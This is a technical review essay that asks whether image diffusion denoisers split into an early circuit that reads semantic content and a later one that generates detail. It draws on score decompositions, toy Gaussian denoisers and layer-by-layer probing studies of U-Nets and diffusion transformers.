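# Separable circuits for semantic representation and generation in image diffusion models

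## Denoising networks, and what it means for two circuits to be separable

An image diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and using one neural network, the denoiser, to remove a little of it at a time. Engineers train the denoiser only to remove noise they have added to images, but its internal activations come to encode much of what an image shows, such as the kind of object and the position of its parts. This has led to the proposal that early layers extract a representation and later layers generate from it. *Efficient Generative Model Training via Embedded Representation Warmup* (2025) calls this arrangement a "diffusion circuit". Judging the proposal requires knowing how denoisers work and having a definition of "separable" that a network could fail to meet.

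### Adding noise and removing it

Let z be an image, written as an array of numbers, and let ε be an array of the same shape filled with random draws from a normal distribution. The noised image at noise level t is

z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε, with α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t.

At t = 0 this is the clean image, at t = 0.25 it is three quarters image and one quarter noise, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) and *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (Ji, Martens and Lucey, 2026) both use this straight-line schedule. Other models use different curves for α and σ, but the principle is the same.

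As t rises, z_t moves in a straight line from z to ε. Its rate of change, ε − z, is the velocity, which the denoiser learns to predict. Each training step draws an image, a noise array and a value of t, feeds z_t and t into the denoiser, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the output v and the true ε − z. Some models predict the noise ε instead. The choice matters fairly little, because v and z_t together give estimates of both the clean image, z_t − t·v, and the noise, z_t + (1 − t)·v.

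The network cannot predict ε − z exactly, because many different images could have produced the same z_t. Under a squared-error loss, the best possible output is the average of ε − z over all of those images, weighted by how probable each one is given z_t. If z_t holds enough evidence to tell a dog's head from a loaf of bread, a network that uses this evidence makes a smaller error than one that averages over both. Recognizing what is in the picture can therefore lower the loss, even though the loss has no explicit term for it.

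To generate an image, the sampler starts with fresh noise at t = 1. At each step, it runs the denoiser and moves a small distance against the predicted velocity v, so z_t − Δ·v becomes the input at noise level t − Δ. Ji and colleagues take 250 steps. The denoiser uses the same weights at every step, but its input changes from nearly pure noise to an almost finished image, so a division of labour found at one noise level may not hold at another.

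### The autoencoder

Many of these models denoise a smaller array, called a latent, rather than the image's pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann et al., 2021) first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses an image into a latent and the second reconstructs the image from it. It then trains the diffusion model only on latents, so z in the formulas above stands for a latent. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), a 256 × 256 image with three colour channels becomes a 32 × 32 × 4 latent, which has 48 times fewer numbers. After denoising, the autoencoder's second network turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

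Latent diffusion models compress images first because most of the bits in a digital image describe detail too fine for anyone to notice. Rombach and colleagues wanted the autoencoder to remove that detail and leave the diffusion model to learn what they call the semantic and conceptual composition of the data. The compression is often lossy, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains, so the decoder cannot recover everything the encoder discards. This complicates the question of two circuits, because the decoder renders some of the fine texture, outside the denoiser, and "detail" in a latent model means detail at the scale of the latent. The autoencoder's encoder is also different from the supposed reading part of the denoiser, though the two are easy to confuse. The encoder compresses clean images for training, and generating a picture from scratch does not use it.

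### Two kinds of denoiser

Rombach and colleagues used a U-Net, the usual denoiser of the time. *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes its structure. A contracting path shrinks the image in stages while increasing the number of channels, the values stored at each position. The input reaches its most compressed and abstract form at the bottleneck, and an expanding path then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry activations from each stage of the contracting path to the expanding stage of the same resolution, so detail can bypass the bottleneck. The layers are mostly convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, with some attention layers at the lower resolutions. Rombach and colleagues added cross-attention to bring in text. At each image position, the network computes a query, compares it with keys computed from the words of the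 prompt, and takes in a weighted mixture of the words' values.

Unlike a U-Net's shape, a diffusion transformer's gives no hint of where reading might end and generating begin. Peebles and Xie cut the latent into small square patches and turn each into a vector, or token. With 2 × 2 patches, a 32 × 32 latent gives 256 tokens. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks of identical design, 28 in the largest model, DiT-XL. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between patches, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on each patch separately. A final linear layer converts the tokens into the prediction. The SiT models, which recur throughout this literature, keep this architecture but are trained to predict velocity on the straight-line schedule. Ji and colleagues describe diffusion transformers as a dominant backbone for image generation.

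The network also needs the noise level and, usually, a class label or a text prompt. Peebles and Xie compared several ways of supplying the noise level and class label, and got the best results from adaptive layer normalisation. The model adds a vector for t to a vector for the class, and each block uses the sum to compute a scale and shift for its activations and a gate on its output. A late block in a class-conditional model therefore receives the class directly and does not have to depend on earlier blocks having recognised anything.

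Each block adds its output to its input, and the running sum is the residual stream. If h₀ is the set of tokens made from the noisy latent and f₁, f₂, f₃ are what the first three blocks compute, then

h₃ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₁) + f₃(h₂).

Ji and colleagues write out the same expansion for a full stack to show that shallow features persist in deep layers. The noisy input is still a term in the sum at the last block, unless some block has added something that cancels it. The architecture therefore doesn't force the network, at any depth, to stop using the input and work only from a summary.

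### Measuring pictures and measuring representations

The standard score for generated images is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It passes a large set of generated images (50,000 by convention) and a set of real ones through Inception, an older image classifier, and records the activations of a late layer. It then summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those activations and computes

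FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½).

Lower FID is better, and DiT-XL reached 2.27 on 256 × 256 ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Peebles and Xie warn that small implementation details shift the score. Classifier-free guidance, a sampling trick that exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the class label, also shifts it, so scores with and without guidance are not comparable. A more basic limitation is that FID compares whole populations of images. A model that drew cats for the label "dog" and dogs for the label "cat" could score as well as a correct one. And if damaging a layer makes FID worse, we can't tell from the score whether the objects went wrong or only their texture.

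Researchers use probes to study what information the network holds internally. Ji and colleagues follow a typical procedure. They add noise to an image at a chosen t, run the frozen denoiser on it, and average the token vectors after one block into a single vector per image. A linear probe is a single layer of weights trained to predict the ImageNet class from that vector. A nearest-neighbour probe requires no training and assigns each image the majority class among the labelled images whose vectors are closest. They repeat this for each block and several noise levels. They also give the denoiser the "null" class instead of the true label, because otherwise the probe could recover the label they had supplied.

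Researchers usually judge a denoiser's probe accuracy against that of a pretrained encoder such as DINOv2, which Meta trained on clean images, without labels, to produce general-purpose features. Yu and colleagues compare denoisers with DINOv2 in two ways. They run the same linear probe on both, and they compute an alignment score, CKNNA, which measures how similar two networks are in which images they place near each other.

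### Circuits

The term "circuit" comes from research on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components (attention layers, MLPs) or features within them, and its edges are the flow of information between nodes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds the working criterion that the subgraph should be sparse and recover a substantial fraction of the full model's performance.

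Researchers test a candidate circuit by intervening on it. A circuit is necessary if knocking it out degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when all activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from an irrelevant input. It is specific if changing it leaves other behaviours unchanged. The main tool is activation patching, which takes an activation from one run, inserts it into another and measures the change in output. In a denoiser, one might take the tenth block's activations from a run on a noised cat image, insert them into a run on a noised dog image, and see whether the output becomes more cat-like. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

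Work on diffusion models often uses "circuit" more loosely, to mean a run of consecutive layers. Such a run is a much coarser object, and showing that it is necessary is less impressive because removing ten of 28 blocks would impair almost anything the model does.

### Four tests of separability

Two circuits are separable to the extent that someone can locate, damage, train or replace one independently of the other, and each of these could be tested by experiment.

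*Location.* Some identifiable layers or components should do the reading, and others the generating. Probes and circuit-discovery methods can both provide evidence about this. It is the easiest of the four tests to pass, but circuits found in different places may still be the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different structures, but they worked about equally well on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

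Selective damage is one test of separability. Damaging the reading part should spoil the semantics of the output but spare the detail, giving a crisp, well-textured picture of the wrong thing. Damaging the generating part should leave a recognisable object, badly rendered. The test needs both results. If damaging early layers spoils only the semantics, semantics may just be more fragile than detail, in which case damage anywhere would have had the same effect. The test also requires separate measures of semantics and detail, which FID does not provide.

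Under the handover test, the second part should be able to work from the first part's output. This version of the test is trivial to pass. Yu and colleagues write the denoiser as an encoder f followed by a decoder g, so that v = g(f(z_t)), but any stack of layers can be cut this way at any depth, since the later blocks of a transformer receive only the residual stream and the conditioning. A useful test must distinguish a semantic representation from one that simply carries everything. It can't require the first part's output to be purely semantic while withholding the noisy latent from the second part. Rearranging the noising formula gives v = (z_t − z)/t, so the correct output depends on the exact values of the noisy latent, which a description such as "a dog, facing left" does not contain. A fair version of the test therefore gives the second part the noisy latent as well, and checks whether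 the first part's output supplies the content. The two-part network that Ji and colleagues study fits this version, since its decoder receives z_t together with the encoder's features.

Two parts of a network are separable by *replacement* if we can freeze one, share it between tasks or denoising steps, or swap it for something else while the other still works. This is the most useful kind of separability for an engineer. If a swap works in an existing network with no further training, that is strong evidence that the network was already separable at that point. Training the rest of the network around the new part gives weaker evidence, because it shows only that a network can be separable there.

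### Why the tests can disagree

A network may well pass some of these tests and fail others. One cause is redundancy. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours run through several parallel pathways, so removing one changes little because another takes over. A reading part with a backup would therefore look unnecessary in a damage experiment even if it normally does the reading. Damage experiments can also make distinct functions look inseparable. Later layers were trained only on well-formed activations from earlier ones, so scrambling the early layers gives them inputs unlike anything from training, and detail may collapse along with semantics. The same blocks may also do both jobs. A probe could then find a clear peak of semantic content in the middle of the network, even though any damage there impairs both functions.

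A probe can show that the class is recoverable from a layer's activations, but not that any later layer uses it. Whatever an early block writes to the residual stream stays in the sum by default, so a probe at block 20 may be detecting something that block 5 wrote and no later block used. A powerful enough probe can also work out the class itself, since a lightly noised image still shows its subject. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes, along with two baselines: the same probe on random representations, and the same probe trained on randomly assigned labels.

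Testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. One method, amnesic probing, finds the direction in activation space along which the probe separates the classes, removes that component from the activations, and runs the rest of the network. If the output gets worse, the network was probably using the information, provided the removal did not also remove other information. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because another copy of the information may remain elsewhere in the network.

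## The proposal: early layers extract a representation, later layers generate from it

In *Efficient Generative Model Training via Embedded Representation Warmup*, Deyuan Liu, Peng Sun, Xufeng Li and Tao Lin divide their "diffusion circuit" into three stages. The pixel-to-latent stage is the autoencoder's encoder, and the other two are parts of the denoiser. A latent-to-representation circuit R turns the noisy latent into a representation, r_t = R(z_t), that captures what the picture shows. A representation-to-generation circuit G then turns r_t into a less noisy latent. In a diffusion transformer, R would be the early blocks and G the later ones.

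Liu and colleagues propose that early layers primarily learn semantic features and deeper layers specialise in producing the output, though they say every layer contributes to both tasks. They support this proposal with experiments in which matching the earliest blocks to a pretrained image encoder helped more than matching later ones.

They also argue that ordinary training entangles the two tasks, and that a network would learn more easily if engineers separated them. Ji and colleagues similarly describe semantic abstraction and the reconstruction of fine detail as "implicitly coupled" in standard diffusion transformers. This is slightly at odds with the claim about layers. If early layers already specialise in semantics, an ordinary denoiser contains the two circuits, at least in outline. But if ordinary training thoroughly entangles the tasks, the circuits aren't separable, though a better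 training method might make them so. A training method that targets early layers could succeed in either case.

### The argument from the score

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which concerns the score. Let p(z_t) be the probability density of noisy latents at noise level t. The score, ∇ log p(z_t), is a vector pointing in the direction in which the log of this density rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness. Anyone who knows the score can work out the ideal denoiser's output. On the straight-line schedule, the best estimate of the clean latent is

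ẑ = (z_t + t² ∇ log p(z_t)) / (1 − t),

and the velocity follows from it. A way of dividing up the score might therefore be a way of dividing up the denoiser's job.

The proposed division is

∇ log p(z_t) = ∇ log p(r_t) + ∇ log p(z_t | r_t),

with every gradient taken with respect to z_t. The first term on the right, the "representation score", is the direction that makes the latent's representation more probable. The second, the "generation score", is the direction that makes the latent more probable among those with the same representation.

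Liu and colleagues assume that r_t is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it captures everything about z_t that generation needs. They also take the two scores to be orthogonal on average: over all the noisy latents that share a given r_t, the inner product of the two vectors averages to zero. They then write the network's output as a sum, R(z_t) + G(r_t), put it into the squared-error loss, and drop the cross term because of the orthogonality. Leaving out a weight that depends on t, the result is

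L ≈ E‖R(z_t) − ∇ log p(r_t)‖² + E‖G(r_t) − ∇ log p(z_t | r_t)‖²,

where E is an average over training examples. There is now one loss for reading and another for generating, and an engineer could in principle train the two parts one after the other.

In one version of the paper, Liu and colleagues call this decomposition an idealisation that rests on strong assumptions. They write that the two components are inevitably coupled in a practical network, and that the analysis is meant to motivate their method rather than serve as a rigorous proof. The caveat is fair but understates the difficulty, because even if we grant the idealisation, the argument does not imply that there are two circuits in different layers.

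### The chain rule holds for any representation

The decomposition comes from taking the gradient of both sides of the chain rule of probability, log p(z_t) = log p(r_t) + log p(z_t | r_t). Apart from technical conditions on the densities, it holds for any deterministic function of z_t, semantic or otherwise, so it doesn't require sufficiency. For example, r_t could be the left half of the latent. If R returns the same constant for every input, the representation score is zero and the generation score is the entire score. If R returns z_t unchanged, the representation score is the entire score and the generation score is zero.

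Engineers have applied the same rule to representations that few people would call semantic. *Wavelet Score-Based Generative Modeling* (2022) factorises the distribution of images into the distribution of a very coarse version and, at each finer scale, the distribution of the missing detail given the coarser version. One score model generates the coarse version and others add the detail. The purpose is numerical. Detail is much closer to a Gaussian distribution once the coarser version is known, so its score is better behaved and generation is faster.

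Suppose R assigns each noisy latent its most probable class label, "dog" or "bread". A small change in z_t almost never changes the label, so log p(r_t) is constant and its gradient is zero except at the border between the classes. A purely semantic representation then contributes nothing to the score, even though a denoiser that misclassified a dog as bread would make a large error. So the two terms don't measure how much of the denoiser's work is recognition and how much is rendering.

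The formula also doesn't express the proposal's claim about depth. In the proposal, R runs first and G works on its result, but the formula is a sum, and a network could compute the terms in either order or in parallel.

### Sufficiency and the split of the loss

Sufficiency matters more, because it is what would allow the second circuit to work from r_t alone. Taken exactly, it is a very demanding condition. When the noise is Gaussian, the probability of a clean latent z given the noisy latent z_t is proportional to

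p(z) · exp(−‖z_t − (1 − t)z‖² / 2t²).

For a second noisy latent, z_t′, the ratio of the two probabilities varies with z as exp((1 − t)(z_t − z_t′)·z / t²). The two noisy latents therefore imply the same distribution over clean latents only if (z_t − z_t′)·z has the same value for every possible z, which never happens unless all clean latents lie in a flat slice of the space. Otherwise, a sufficient r_t would have to distinguish every noisy latent from every other, making it a re-encoding of z_t. A real network can use an approximation, since a difference along a direction in which pictures hardly vary would barely affect the answer, but a short description of the content is still far from sufficient.

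If r_t loses information, a second circuit G that receives only r_t can add nothing. In the left-half example, the generation score averages to exactly zero over all the latents that share a left half, because a conditional density always integrates to one. G has the same input for all of those latents, so its best output under a squared-error loss is their average score, which is zero. If r_t is z_t itself, G also has nothing to add, because the generation score is already zero.

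The same average explains why the orthogonality assumption holds in the left-half example. The representation score is the same for every latent with that left half, and the generation score averages to zero over those latents, so their inner product is zero on average. Orthogonality can fail when the representation is a curved function of z_t, as a neural network's features are. Suppose z_t follows a standard normal distribution in three dimensions, and let the representation r_t be its distance from the origin. At distance 1, the full score has length 1 and points inward. The representation score has length 1 and points outward, since the most probable distance is about 1.41. The generation score must therefore have length 2 and point inward, directly opposite the representation score.

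Even where the true scores are orthogonal, the cross term in the loss need not vanish. Call the true representation score a and the true generation score b. The cross term is the average of

2⟨R − a, G − b⟩ = 2(⟨R, G⟩ − ⟨R, b⟩ − ⟨a, G⟩ + ⟨a, b⟩),

an inner product between the two parts' *errors*. Orthogonality of the true scores removes only ⟨a, b⟩. To see how much this matters, let R output the full score, a + b, and let G output nothing. The network then predicts the score perfectly. Its errors are b in the first part and −b in the second, which cancel, but the split loss counts both and comes to 2E‖b‖².

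The denoising loss depends only on the sum of the two outputs, not on how that sum is divided between them. Getting a particular division therefore requires a separate training target. Liu and colleagues add one by training the early blocks to match the features of a pretrained encoder, but those features are not the representation score in the formula.

### A decomposition over denoising steps

*Learning Diffusion Models with Flexible Representation Guidance* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives a decomposition that requires neither sufficiency nor orthogonality. Its representation, written here as r without a subscript, is a pretrained encoder's description of the *clean* image. Since r is not a function of the noisy latent z_t, the model has to infer it from z_t with some uncertainty.

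The paper treats generation as a chain of steps from pure noise to a clean image, with a representation r introduced at some noise level s. The joint probability of the chain and r factors into ordinary denoising steps above s, a prediction of r from the current noisy latent at s, and denoising steps below s that use both r and the current latent. This factorisation is exact for every s, and the ideal components are the same whichever s is chosen. When the components are imperfect, the choice of s matters, because introducing r at a higher noise level helps more of the later steps but requires the model to predict r from a noisier latent.

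Because every placement is exact, Wang and colleagues can also average over placements. Putting all the weight at the start gives the existing method RCG, which generates a representation and then a picture from it. Spreading the weight evenly and making some approximations gives the representation alignment of Yu and colleagues, in which r gains influence as the noise falls. The resulting training objective includes a term for predicting r from the noisy latent, so reading has its own loss here. That term exists because Wang and colleagues added r to the model as an extra variable, with a pretrained encoder supplying the targets.

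This supports a two-part account of generation better than the score argument does, and the second part still has access to the noisy latent. But it divides the work between predictions and doesn't specify which layers of a network should make them.

### A denoiser small enough to write out

A hypothetical denoiser for single numbers, not taken from any of the papers discussed here, can illustrate the two stages. The clean data are split equally between two classes, one with mean +2 and the other with mean −2, and each class is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5. The noise level is t = 0.5, and the denoiser receives z_t = 0.3.

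It first has to infer the class. Noising moves the class centres to +1 and −1 and gives each class a variance of 0.5² × 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The log-odds of the positive class are 2 × 0.3 / 0.3125 = 1.92, or a probability of about 0.87.

It then needs an estimate of the clean value for each class. If the number came from the positive class, the best estimate is 2 + 0.4 × (0.3 − 1) = 1.72. The factor 0.4 is 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.3125, and it converts a deviation from the noised centre into the expected deviation from the clean one. For the negative class the estimate is −2 + 0.4 × (0.3 + 1) = −1.48. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives the exact output:

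0.872 × 1.72 + 0.128 × (−1.48) ≈ 1.31.

Larger mixtures work the same way. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024), the optimal denoiser for a mixture of any number of Gaussians is a weighted sum of the components' denoisers. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for the score, in which each weight is the probability that the noisy input came from that component. This probability depends on how common each component is, how widely it spreads, and how far the input lies from its centre.

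We can now damage one stage at a time. If we fix the class probability at one half, the output drops to 0.12, a value between the two classes that resembles neither. If we keep the class inference intact but withhold z_t from the second stage, so that it can only mix the class means +2 and −2, the output is about 1.49. The table shows the same calculation for this input at two other noise levels.

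| Noise level | Probability of positive class | Exact output | Class fixed at one half | Class means only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.98 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.31 | 0.12 | 1.49 |
| t = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

At t = 0.9 the class means are almost enough, because so noisy an input holds little information about where a number lies within its class. At t = 0.1 they give a badly wrong answer. The input is then nearly clean, and the denoiser mostly has to preserve it. (An input of 0.3 would be rare at that noise level, since both classes lie well away from it.)

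An exact denoiser averages over the classes when the class is unclear from the input, as the row for t = 0.9 shows, so an output between the classes is not always a sign of damage. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example with two Gaussian clusters. An image-restoration algorithm repeatedly applies the exact denoiser, and its reconstructions collapse towards the midpoint between the clusters.

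In the toy case, a second stage could recover the input z_t from the exact class probability, because there is only one number to denoise and the log-odds at t = 0.5 are 6.4 × z_t. This doesn't carry over to images, where the probabilities for the 1,000 classes usually used with ImageNet are too few to determine a latent of 4,096 numbers.

### Two stages in one layer

The calculation has two stages, but a network can carry it out without two sets of layers. At t = 0.5, the exact denoiser simplifies to

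ẑ = 0.4 z_t + 1.6 tanh(3.2 z_t).

A direct connection from the input supplies the first term, and a single hidden unit supplies the second. For z_t = 0.3, these terms are 0.12 and about 1.19. The hidden unit's activation, about 0.74, is the probability of the positive class minus that of the negative class, so a probe would easily recover the class from it. The unit's incoming weight extracts this representation, and its outgoing weight generates from it. We could alter either weight separately, but the network has only one hidden layer, so no boundary separates layers that extract from layers that generate.

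A deep transformer has far more ways to arrange its computation. It could infer the class in its first few blocks and use it in the last few, refine its guess and its output together in every block, or infer the class several times in different places. If all of these networks compute the same function, they have the same denoising loss. Training may still be more likely to produce one of them, because some arrangements are easier to find by gradient descent or use fewer blocks, but this depends on training and architecture and can't be derived from the formula for the ideal output.

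The two-stage form doesn't single out semantic classes either. For any labelling of the data, the best estimate of the clean latent is

ẑ = Σ_c P(c | z_t) · E[z | z_t, c],

where c runs over the labels. The labels could be dog and bread, or they could be odd and even file numbers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* includes the extreme case of a finite training set in which each example is a component of its own. The optimal denoiser is then a weighted average of the training examples. The first stage infers which example lies under the noise, and the second has nothing left to infer, because each label already fixes the clean image.

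Semantic labels may still be more useful than others to a network of limited size. The label "dog" helps the denoiser predict fur, ears and eyes across many patches, while an odd file number helps it predict almost nothing. This is a reasonable argument for expecting a trained denoiser to represent objects somewhere, but it depends on the statistics of photographs and the network's capacity, which are not part of the chain rule.

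### When the data have several levels

Real images have more than one level of structure, and theory supports the proposal somewhat better for data of this kind. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) uses synthetic data built as a tree. A class at the root determines a few high-level features, each of those determines several lower-level ones, and so on down to the leaves, which represent the pixels. Because the rules are known, an algorithm called belief propagation can compute the ideal denoiser exactly.

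*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) writes out the steps. The algorithm starts at the leaves, with the evidence that the noisy input gives about each one. To judge how well a possible parent feature y fits the s features below it, it computes

Σ ψ(y, a₁, …, a_s) · ν(a₁) · … · ν(a_s),

where the sum runs over all combinations of lower features, ν(a) is the support already found for a feature, and ψ encodes how the rules link y to that combination. It repeats this level by level until it reaches the class. A downward pass then carries information from the root back to the leaves, so that each feature also benefits from what the rest of the tree implies about it. Combining the upward and downward messages gives the probability of each feature, including the clean value of each leaf.

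This algorithm first works up to the class, then down to the detail. But the downward pass also uses messages from the upward pass as it descends, and the estimate for each leaf still depends on the noisy evidence at that leaf, so the detail isn't generated from a single finished representation at the top. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* likens this to a U-Net with its skip connections. It cites later theoretical work showing that U-Nets can approximate the algorithm effectively, but leaves open whether trained U-Nets learn something like it.

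Engineers can also build this order into a network, as in DDT, the two-part network that Ji and colleagues study. Another example is the network in *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026), whose encoder passes only a compact representation to its decoder. An ordinary diffusion transformer has no such constraint, so it could run an upward and a downward pass in successive groups of blocks or interleave them throughout.

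## Semantic content at each layer, measured with probes

If early layers extract a representation and later layers generate from it, classifiers trained on each layer's activations should identify the object more accurately with depth, then level off or get worse. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since 2021, and in most of the denoisers they tested, accuracy rises and then falls. However, the peak varies in depth between studies, and the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the network has discarded any semantic content.

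### One probe for each layer

To draw a curve over depth, an experimenter runs noised images through the frozen denoiser, averages each block's tokens, and trains a fresh linear probe for every block. In the largest SiT model, 1,152 numbers make up the averaged vector h̄ for the image. The probe computes a score for every class,

s = W h̄ + b,

and picks the class with the highest score. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, W and b contain about 1.15 million numbers, and training changes nothing else.

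*Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) set out a version of this protocol, later followed by Yu and colleagues, that normalises the averaged vector and trains the linear layer for 90 passes through the training images. Accuracy also depends on t and is usually highest with little noise, so many studies search over layers and noise levels together.

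Without a label or prompt, no layer can hold more information about the class than the noisy input does. Rising accuracy therefore means that successive blocks rearrange the information into a form that a linear probe can use. This is a reasonable meaning for "reading", but it makes the result depend on the kind of probe. Low accuracy at a layer can mean either that the information is absent or that it is in a form the probe can't use.

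### Early results

*Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models* (Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021) probed individual pixels rather than whole images. It took U-Nets trained without labels on photographs of horses and of faces, and enlarged the activations of all 18 decoder blocks (those in the expanding path) to the size of the image, so that every pixel had its own vector. A small MLP then assigned each pixel to one of 21 categories for the horses or 34 for the faces. The MLP was trained on only 20 hand-labelled images and tested on another 20. The score was mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions for a category overlap, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over categories.

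Blocks in the middle of the decoder scored highest at every noise level. Blocks nearer the bottleneck were relatively better at large objects, and blocks nearer the output at small ones. Baranchuk and colleagues scored 65.0% on horses by combining five decoder blocks at three low noise levels, compared with 63.4% for MAE, a network trained to fill in missing patches of images. The U-Nets had evidently learned a good deal about the parts of a horse from denoising.

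In *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners* (2023), Xiang, Yang and colleagues used linear probes to classify whole images. Their best U-Nets, again trained without labels, reached 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and 50.0% on the harder Tiny-ImageNet. The best activations for CIFAR-10 came from the sixth of 15 blocks in the expanding path, some way past the bottleneck. They also probed DiT-XL, which was trained on ImageNet, with its label input set to null. Its best block was the 12th of 28 for CIFAR-10, at 84.3%, and the 13th for Tiny-ImageNet, at 66.3%.

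Chen and colleagues treated the first 12 blocks of a 24-block diffusion transformer as an encoder and measured 57.5% probe accuracy on ImageNet. They wanted to improve recognition even if generation got worse, so they removed the class labels, dropped two of the autoencoder's training losses, and changed the noise schedule to train more on cleaner images. Accuracy rose to 63.4%, while FID worsened from 11.6 to 93.2.

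So semantic features can become easier to probe while image generation gets much worse. Xiang and colleagues similarly found that a model trained with only 64 noise levels could not produce meaningful images but had lost less than three points of probe accuracy. During ordinary training, however, they found that representations improved as generation did, at least until the probes began to overfit. These results are consistent with generation needing more than good semantic features. They are weak evidence for two circuits, because Chen and colleagues changed the autoencoder and the training noise along with the denoiser, and any of these changes could have made the images worse.

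Chen and colleagues call their division into encoder and decoder artificial. When they moved the dividing point in their final model, a much simplified denoising autoencoder, accuracy was highest with the division at exactly half the model's depth.

### The peak in an ordinary SiT

Yu and colleagues probed SiT-XL after seven million training steps without representation alignment. Probe accuracy on ImageNet peaked at layer 20 of 28 and then fell quickly. They suggest that the network has to shift away from semantics in its last layers to produce high-frequency detail. A DiT model trained to predict noise showed a similar pattern.

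Even at its peak, SiT scores well below DINOv2 on the same kind of probe. SiT compares slightly better on the alignment score, where its features resemble DINOv2's more closely than MAE's do, but less closely than those of MoCo v3, another encoder trained without labels. Larger models and longer training bring SiT closer to DINOv2, though much of the gap remains after the full seven million steps.

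The gap is only weak evidence against a reading part, because DINOv2 never has to generate images and its training can discard detail that a denoiser must keep. The position of the peak is a bigger problem for the proposal. If the reading part ended at layer 20, it would take up about 70% of the network and leave eight blocks for generation, which doesn't fit the description "early layers". However, Liu and colleagues based their claim about early layers on where a training intervention helped most, which need not be where semantics are easiest to decode in a network trained without it.

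### Different models, different best layers

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, in *Revelio* (2025), compared several pretrained models with two tools, using an empty prompt by default. One tool is a k-sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active units. If x is the layer's activation vector, averaged over positions, the units' values are

u = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

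where TopK keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. A linear map then tries to rebuild x from u. With so few units active for each picture, a single unit often comes to stand for something recognisable. In one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image U-Net, Kim and colleagues found a unit for Persian cats, and in a later layer one for grassy backgrounds.

To measure how class-specific the units are, they took the ten images that activate each unit most and computed the standard deviation of their class labels. A unit that responds to a single class scores zero. The measure is crude because it treats labels as numbers, so a unit that mixes classes 3 and 4 looks purer than one that mixes classes 3 and 30. The table gives the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on photographs of pet breeds, on Caltech-101 (a set of varied everyday objects) and on ImageNet. Lower scores mean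 purer units, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Layer of the U-Net | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First expanding stage | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second expanding stage | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| Third expanding stage | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

The purest units are in the second expanding stage for pet breeds and at the bottleneck for the other two sets. Kim and colleagues propose that overall shape, which the bottleneck provides compactly, is enough to tell a sailing ship from an elephant, but that telling dog breeds apart requires finer features that appear later.

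The other tool, a classifier with four convolutional layers, gives a different result for Caltech-101. It is most accurate on the second expanding stage for every dataset plotted, although that stage's lead over the bottleneck is much smaller on Caltech-101 than on pets. This disagreement is not too surprising, because the sparse autoencoder uses activations averaged over the image and the purity score is calculated for one unit at a time, whereas the classifier uses the location of each activation and can combine many impure ones. Which layer appears most semantic can therefore depend on the tool, even for the same network and images.

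The pet photographs also allow a comparison between models. At low noise, the classifier's accuracy was:

| Model | Bottleneck | Second expanding stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (latents) | 70.0% | 88.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (latents) | 56.8% | 84.7% |
| DeepFloyd-IF (pixels) | 61.2% | 84.1% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 differ mainly in their training data and text encoder. Probes on both models score higher at the second expanding stage than at the bottleneck, but at the bottleneck version 2.1 scores 13 points lower than version 1.5. Training data or the text encoder can therefore change how much a layer reveals even when the architecture stays the same. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also shows a dip at the first expanding stage, between the bottleneck and the peak, which DeepFloyd-IF, a model that denoises pixels directly, lacks. Kim and colleagues caution that DeepFloyd-IF also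 differs in its training data, cross-attention and input resolution, so the missing dip may be unrelated to denoising pixels.

A dip in semantic content followed by a higher peak is hard to reconcile with a single transition from representation to generation. Kim and colleagues describe the content as going from coarse to fine and back to coarse with depth. In a U-Net, skip connections may partly explain this pattern.

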